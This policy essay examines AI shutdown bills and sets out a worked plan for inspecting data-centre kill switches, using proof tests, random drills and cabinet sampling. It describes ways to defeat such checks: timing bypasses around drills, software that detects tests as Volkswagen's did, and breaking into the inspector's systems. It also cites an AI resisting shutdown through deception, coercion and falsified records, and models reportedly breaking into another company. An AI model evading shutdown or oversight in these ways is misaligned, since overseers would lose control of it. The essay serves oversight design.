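Campaign groups consider voluntary access insufficient. ARI (2026), Consumer Reports and other organisations told Senate leaders in a letter that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and asked for mandatory, independent audits. The experience of nuclear inspectors supports making audits mandatory, since Iran and North Korea repeatedly cut back monitoring after criticism.

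### Who may order a shutdown

Supporters of letting the government order AI shutdowns point to a gap in the law. In the sponsors' announcement, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, says no law guarantees that companies can shut down a system that malfunctions or escapes human control. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network adds that developers who can stop their agents will win customers in higher-stakes markets. Congressman Ted Lieu's office also cites a poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. That result supports requiring companies to have a switch, but voters could want this without wanting an official to decide when to use it.

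The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic's models is a stronger argument for the AI Kill Switch Act. The government has already shut down AI systems with a law meant for exports, so rejecting the Act would not free companies from the risk of a shutdown. Under the Act, the Secretary would at least have to find that a defined kind of incident had occurred and report to Congress. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and could also go to a federal appeals court.

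But those protections are slow. The Secretary would have up to five days to consider the company's petition, and the system would stay off during that time. If the Secretary did not answer, the petition would fail. A hospital or bank that depended on the model would have to manage without it. The Secretary must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the general rule, but the bill does not repeat this requirement for individual orders.

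The power is also broad, because a loss of control includes any case in which a covered system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. An agent that was supposed to tidy a customer database but started emailing the customers might qualify. The order would have to be proportionate, so that case should not lead to a full shutdown, but the Secretary would decide what was proportionate.

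Anthropic has proposed a much narrower power. Politico obtained the company's confidential draft bill in October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. The government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators, whom the companies could pay, would have to report such a risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment.

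These limits would protect customers from unnecessary shutdowns, but they require officials to show that a disaster is imminent, which is difficult without good monitoring. Seventy-two hours may be reasonable for a decision about a future release, but it is far too long when an agent has already broken into another company. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic has said it will revise the bill.

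Bureau of AI criticises California's recommendations and the SAFE AI Act for the opposite problem. An "emergency" and a "serious and immediate danger" are matters of judgement, and the published summaries do not specify what evidence would establish either. An official might wait too long or act on a false alarm.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the government would order a shutdown and the company would operate the switch. This avoids part of NVIDIA's objection to kill switches in chips, because the government would not need a channel into the computers that hackers could discover. But it means officials would depend on equipment they had never seen working. If the company refused or the switch failed, officials could impose fines and go to court, but neither would stop the model that day.

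The Act asks the Secretary to consider measures milder than a full shutdown, such as slowing a system down, disabling one of its abilities or moving users to an earlier version. An official with recent evidence that a company can suspend a single agent within a minute has good reason to order only that. Without such evidence, a full shutdown may seem safer. Routine inspections can provide this evidence, so they should appeal to people who worry about government overreach as well as to those who worry about AI.

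## Shutdown drills and a worked inspection plan for one data centre

The simplest way to find out whether a company can suspend an AI agent is to have it suspend one while an inspector watches. Warhead inspectors can't run a comparable test, but an AI inspector can test a shutdown control as often as the host will accept the interruption. Feldgoise and colleagues compare AI kill switches with the automatic safety systems that halt refineries and chemical plants in hazardous conditions. Engineers have long tested those systems routinely.

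### How process plants test an emergency shutdown

In a typical plant's safety system, a sensor detects that the pressure in a vessel is too high and a controller signals a valve to close. The system may not have to act for years, so a stuck valve can go unnoticed until an emergency. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, explains that the chance of a hidden fault grows until someone finds and repairs it.

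Technicians therefore run proof tests, which are scheduled tests meant to reveal hidden faults. When they override a sensor to work on it, they log who set the override, why, and when it has to end, because a forgotten override leaves the plant unprotected. Before the plant starts up, a review team that includes someone from outside the design team assesses the whole system. In a trade article, Morton writes that an installed system complies only until its first proof test is due, although people commonly assume it stays certified. Under a guideline from the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF, operators then report and classify failures, recalculate the failure rates and adjust the time between tests.

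A test can also leave a control broken. On the night of 10 December 2005, petrol was flowing into a tank at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire. According to the official report, Competent Authority Strategic Management Group's *Buncefield*, the tank had a gauge for staff to watch and an independent switch that should have stopped the filling automatically. The gauge stuck and the switch did not work, so petrol overflowed and its vapour exploded. OHS Online (2011) reports that the switch needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position, and that the supplier had not explained this. According to HSE's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites*, whoever tests such a switch raises the lever to imitate a high liquid level and must then lock it back in place, or the switch may not work afterwards. An inspector who watches a data centre's cut-off pass a test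 should therefore stay until someone has reset it, and then seal it.

### The proof-test formula

Engineers use a simple approximation to estimate how likely a safety system is to fail when the plant needs it. For a single channel, which has no backup, it is

average probability of failure on demand = *λT*/2

where *λ* is the rate of dangerous faults that nobody notices and *T* is the time between tests. A fault is equally likely to occur at any point between two tests, so on average it lasts for half the interval before a test reveals it.

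Suppose a data centre's cut-off develops a hidden fault once in 50 years on average, which is a rate of 0.02 a year.

| Time between tests | Calculation | Chance that the cut-off fails when needed |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 | 1 in 100 |
| One month | 0.02 × 1/12 ÷ 2 | 1 in 1,200 |

HSE's *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example* limits the formula to systems that a plant needs no more than once a year. The formula would suit a cut-off for a whole data centre, but not a command that staff use every day to block customers' accounts.

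The formula also assumes that a test reveals every fault. In HSE's example, a valve develops hidden faults at a rate of 0.016 a year, and the plant can test it fully only every four years. The valve's average chance of failure is 0.032. A partial test every three months, which moves the valve partway, reduces this to about 0.015. Running the partial test every hour would still leave it at 0.014, because some faults appear only in the full test. Similarly, if a data centre's drills only cut the power to one row of servers, they never test the main breaker.

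Some parts cannot survive a test. HSE gives the example of canisters that release powder to suppress an explosion. A chip enclosure that destroys the chip when someone opens it would have the same problem, so engineers could test only a sample.

A more serious limitation is that the formula covers only random faults, and a dishonest company can plan around the test dates. If the test is always on the first of the month, an engineer can reconnect the cut-off the evening before and disconnect it the morning after. The cut-off would be out of action more than 90 per cent of the time, yet it would pass every test and the formula would still give 1 in 1,200.

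### How Volkswagen's cars passed their tests

Volkswagen automated this kind of cheating, as it admitted in a statement of facts attached to its 2017 plea agreement with the US Department of Justice. In 2006, its engineers and their supervisors realised that they could not design a diesel engine that both met strict new US limits on nitrogen oxides and attracted enough buyers. Regulators tested cars on rollers, using published driving patterns. The engineers wrote software that recognised these patterns and switched the car into a mode that met the limits. On the road, the software made the emissions controls much less effective, and the cars sometimes emitted 35 times as much nitrogen oxides as the standard allowed.

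Parts began to fail in some customers' cars in 2012. Engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put extra stress on the exhaust system. They reprogrammed the cars to start in road mode and added a check for steering wheel movement, because nobody turns the wheel during a test on rollers. Volkswagen installed the new software in existing cars during maintenance, and employees told regulators that the update was meant to improve the vehicles.

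Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. Two of the three vehicles they tested emitted up to about 40 times the limit. Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014, and supervisors then spent more than a year giving regulators misleading explanations and supposed fixes. The US Environmental Protection Agency issued its notice of violation on 18 September 2015 (EPA, *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*). By then Volkswagen had used the software to fool the agency for seven years (Daly and Krisher, 2015).

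A week later, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing* (Bunker, 2015), a letter from the agency's compliance director, told manufacturers to expect extra tests under conditions like normal driving. It also reminded them that they had to supply production vehicles on request, which makes it harder to prepare a special car for the test.

Someone could rig a shutdown control in the same way. The software could detect a drill from the account that sends the order, the time of day or an unusually light load on the servers, and stop the servers only then. A drill should therefore use live servers under their ordinary load, and the inspector should measure whether they stop rather than rely on the control's own log. Whistleblowers might not expose the cheating. At Volkswagen, at least six supervisors knew about the software, and the project continued after engineers objected in 2006.

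### Designing an unannounced drill

The inspector should choose dates at random. To show that nobody picked a date to hurt the company, the inspector could give the host a hash of the list of dates at the start of the year, then reveal the list at the end. The inspector would need to add a long random number to the list before hashing it, so that the host could not find the dates by trial and error.

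Notice of a drill has to be shorter than the time it takes to restore a disabled control. If removing a bypass takes two days of electrical work, a few hours' notice does little harm. If an engineer can switch a software control back on in seconds, there can be no notice before the shutdown order.

The drills should also vary in what they stop. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that different incidents call for different kill switches, and that an escaped agent could require several at once. An inspector could draw each drill from an agreed list such as this one:

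| Drill | What the inspector measures | How customers stay protected |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend one agent | Whether its traffic ends and its passwords and access tokens stop working | The inspector supplies a harmless agent that runs on the live system |
| Halt the model's output in one hall | Seconds from the order until output ends at the network cable | Other halls take over the work |
| Cut the power to one hall | Current in the cables between the backup batteries and the servers | Other halls take over the work |
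| Shut down the whole site | Output, current and the restart | Customers move to another site during an agreed two-week period |

The position of the power meter matters. On the grid side of the batteries, it would show a fall in power even if the servers kept running on backup supplies. A drill that cuts the power could run as follows:

1. The inspector sends the order through the channel that officials would use in an emergency. This also shows whether anyone answers.
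2. The inspector's own meters and clock record when the current and the traffic stop.
3. While the hall is off, someone tries to restart a server without authorisation. The attempt should fail.
4. The host restarts the hall. The inspector checks that the cut-off is ready to work again and reseals its cabinet.
5. Both sides sign a record of the times, the faults and any repairs that are due.

Some customers cannot tolerate a short interruption. A hospital that uses the model to sort urgent cases needs a fallback, which might be another data centre or a paper procedure. McEachran (2026) argues in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that organisations need a plan for any AI shutdown. The host should test each essential customer's fallback before the first drill, and its duty manager should be able to stop a drill if a fallback fails. The inspector would repeat any stopped drill within a week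 on another unannounced date, because otherwise a company could call off every drill it expected to fail.

A British proposal contains some of these elements. *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026) proposes an amendment to a cyber security bill that would require regular emergency exercises at data centres used for AI, secure channels for shutdown orders, and a review before a data centre resumed work after a real shutdown. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records a companion amendment on general security testing, which would require companies to document the results and show them to a regulator on request. But companies would choose their own test intervals, so the tests would hardly surprise them. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that in September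 the UK government rejected calls for an AI kill switch.

Monitoring controls need drills too. According to Axios, OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before its models broke into Hugging Face in July. An inspector could test this by replaying the agents' recorded activity through the live monitoring system, with names and details changed so that the software could not pass just by recognising the incident. The inspector would time the first alert, the decision to stop and the actual stop separately.

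### Checking 1,000 cabinets

The rest of this example uses an invented data centre and illustrative figures. The site has ten halls and 1,000 sealed cabinets, which hold switchgear, cable junctions and idle equipment that technicians rarely need to reach. Managers secretly order bypasses in ten cabinets so that one hall's servers will keep running after a shutdown order. The bypasses stay in place for 90 days.

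Suppose there are *N* cabinets, someone has altered *D* of them, and an inspector checks *n* at random. If the inspector notices the tampering in an altered cabinet with probability *q*, the chance of finding at least one is approximately

1 − (1 − *qn*/*N*)<sup>*D*</sup>

The fraction *qn*/*N* is the chance that the inspector both picks a particular altered cabinet and notices the tampering. The managers escape only if the inspector detects tampering in none of the ten cabinets.

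| Cabinets checked | Chance of noticing tampering in an altered cabinet | Calculation | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 per cent | 1 − 0.90<sup>10</sup> | About 65 per cent |
| 260 | 100 per cent | 1 − 0.74<sup>10</sup> | About 95 per cent |
| 260 | 50 per cent | 1 − 0.87<sup>10</sup> | About 75 per cent |

At ten minutes each, 260 checks would take two inspectors about three working days.

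The 75 per cent figure assumes that the inspector's chance of missing tampering is independent for each cabinet. But the managers' technicians would probably use the same method on every seal. If that method has a 50 per cent chance of fooling the inspector every time and otherwise never does, the chance of finding the tampering is half of 95 per cent, or about 48 per cent. Checking all 1,000 cabinets would raise it only to 50 per cent, so the inspector would do better to add a different kind of check, such as opening some cabinets and tracing the wires.

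The IAEA samples nuclear material in much the same way. *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017), a Los Alamos training guide, gives detection targets of 90 per cent for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and 50 per cent for less sensitive uranium. For a power station with 100 fuel assemblies, inspectors need to measure only five to reach the 50 per cent target. Five are enough because someone would have to take 15 assemblies to obtain a significant quantity.

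Someone might need to alter only one cabinet to bypass a main breaker. An inspector who checks 260 of the 1,000 cabinets at random has a 26 per cent chance of finding it if a check always detects tampering, and a 13 per cent chance if a check detects it half the time. Random sampling is therefore a poor way to protect the most important cabinets. If 20 cabinets contain equipment that could defeat a whole hall's cut-off, the inspector should check all 20 at every visit and sample the other 980.

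Dividing the cabinets into groups also lets a cheat choose which groups to tamper with. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) assumes that a cheat will choose whatever combination is hardest to detect. In its hypothetical uranium plant, inspectors would have only about an 11 per cent chance of detecting a theft that took roughly a fifth of the stolen material from one group and the rest from another. An inspector at the data centre should likewise calculate the chance of catching the violation that is hardest to detect across the whole site, not just one convenient example.

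### Adding cameras, taps and drills

The inspector starts the year with a full inspection of the cabinets and a shutdown of the whole site. Cameras then monitor the switchgear rooms, and taps record traffic on the external cables. The inspector runs 12 drills during the year, each on a random day in one randomly chosen hall, and makes one unannounced visit to check 260 cabinets. At the end of the year, an independent reviewer compares the log of authorised bypasses with the seals and camera pictures.

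| Layer | Control removed | Control bypassed | Settings weakened | Copies running elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seals | If someone opened a sealed cabinet | If the bypass is inside a sealed cabinet | Only settings changed by hand inside a cabinet | No |
| Cameras | If the work was in view | If the work was in view | Rarely | May show servers leaving, but not files |
| Taps | If a software monitor stops checking the model's answers | If output continues on a tapped cable after a stop order | If a rerun gives different verdicts from the monitor | May record a file leaving, but not the copy running |
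| Drills | If the control is missing on the day | If servers keep running or sending output | If the stop is too slow or a staged attack raises no alert | No |

Seals and drills complement each other. Seals preserve evidence, so if the managers remove the bypasses after 90 days, inspectors may still find a damaged seal on a later visit, even though the cut-off will work in a later drill. A drill can reveal a bypass that someone installed without disturbing any seal.

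Each drill has about a 25 per cent chance of falling within the 90 days and a 10 per cent chance of taking place in the altered hall. The chance that at least one of the 12 drills takes place in that hall during those 90 days is about 26 per cent. If the managers had disabled the cut-offs in all ten halls for 90 days, the chance of a drill testing a disabled cut-off would be about 97 per cent. If they had disabled one hall's cut-off for only a week, the chance would be about 2 per cent, so these drills would almost always miss such a brief violation in a single hall.

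Suppose that the sampling of cabinets, on a visit after the work, has a 75 per cent chance of revealing the bypasses, and that someone reviewing the camera pictures has a 50 per cent chance of noticing the work. The taps add nothing during normal operation, because a power bypass does not change the traffic. If the three remaining layers failed independently, the chance that all of them missed the bypasses would be

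0.25 × 0.50 × 0.74 = 0.09

This would give the inspector about a 91 per cent chance of detection. But suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the managers have broken into the inspector's computers. They could then learn the drill and visit dates, delete camera pictures and alter the seal records. The chance of detection would fall to 80 per cent of 91 per cent, or about 73 per cent. Adding more layers that depended on the same computers could not raise it above 80 per cent.

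An AI system that resists shutdown could create such a shared failure deliberately. Colgan and colleagues list four reasons why officials might have to cut the power: the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, the AI has turned the developer's own monitoring against it, or people cannot agree quickly that they have lost control. A capable system could bring about all four by deceiving or coercing people and falsifying records, so the paper assumes that such a system would try to make them happen together.

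The inspector can reduce the shared weaknesses at some cost. One team could keep the drill dates on paper while another reviewed the camera pictures, and an outside custodian could hold the photographs of the seals. The power meters could have their own batteries and record to a device off the host's network. A break-in at one office would then defeat fewer of the checks.

The drills themselves would take up little of the site's capacity. If each of the 12 drills stopped one hall for half an hour and the full shutdown lasted an hour, the site would lose the equivalent of 1.6 hours of full operation, or about 0.02 per cent of the year. A site that earned $1 billion a year would lose about $180,000 in revenue. A slow restart or a damaged server could increase the loss considerably, so the first drills should take place in a hall with light traffic and spare equipment.

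Brief software changes would remain difficult to detect, as would copies at other sites. An engineer could disable a software control for ten minutes between drills and then restore it without breaking any seals. Continuous records from the taps might reveal this if the control was a monitor that checked the model's answers, but not if it was a stop command that nobody used during those ten minutes.
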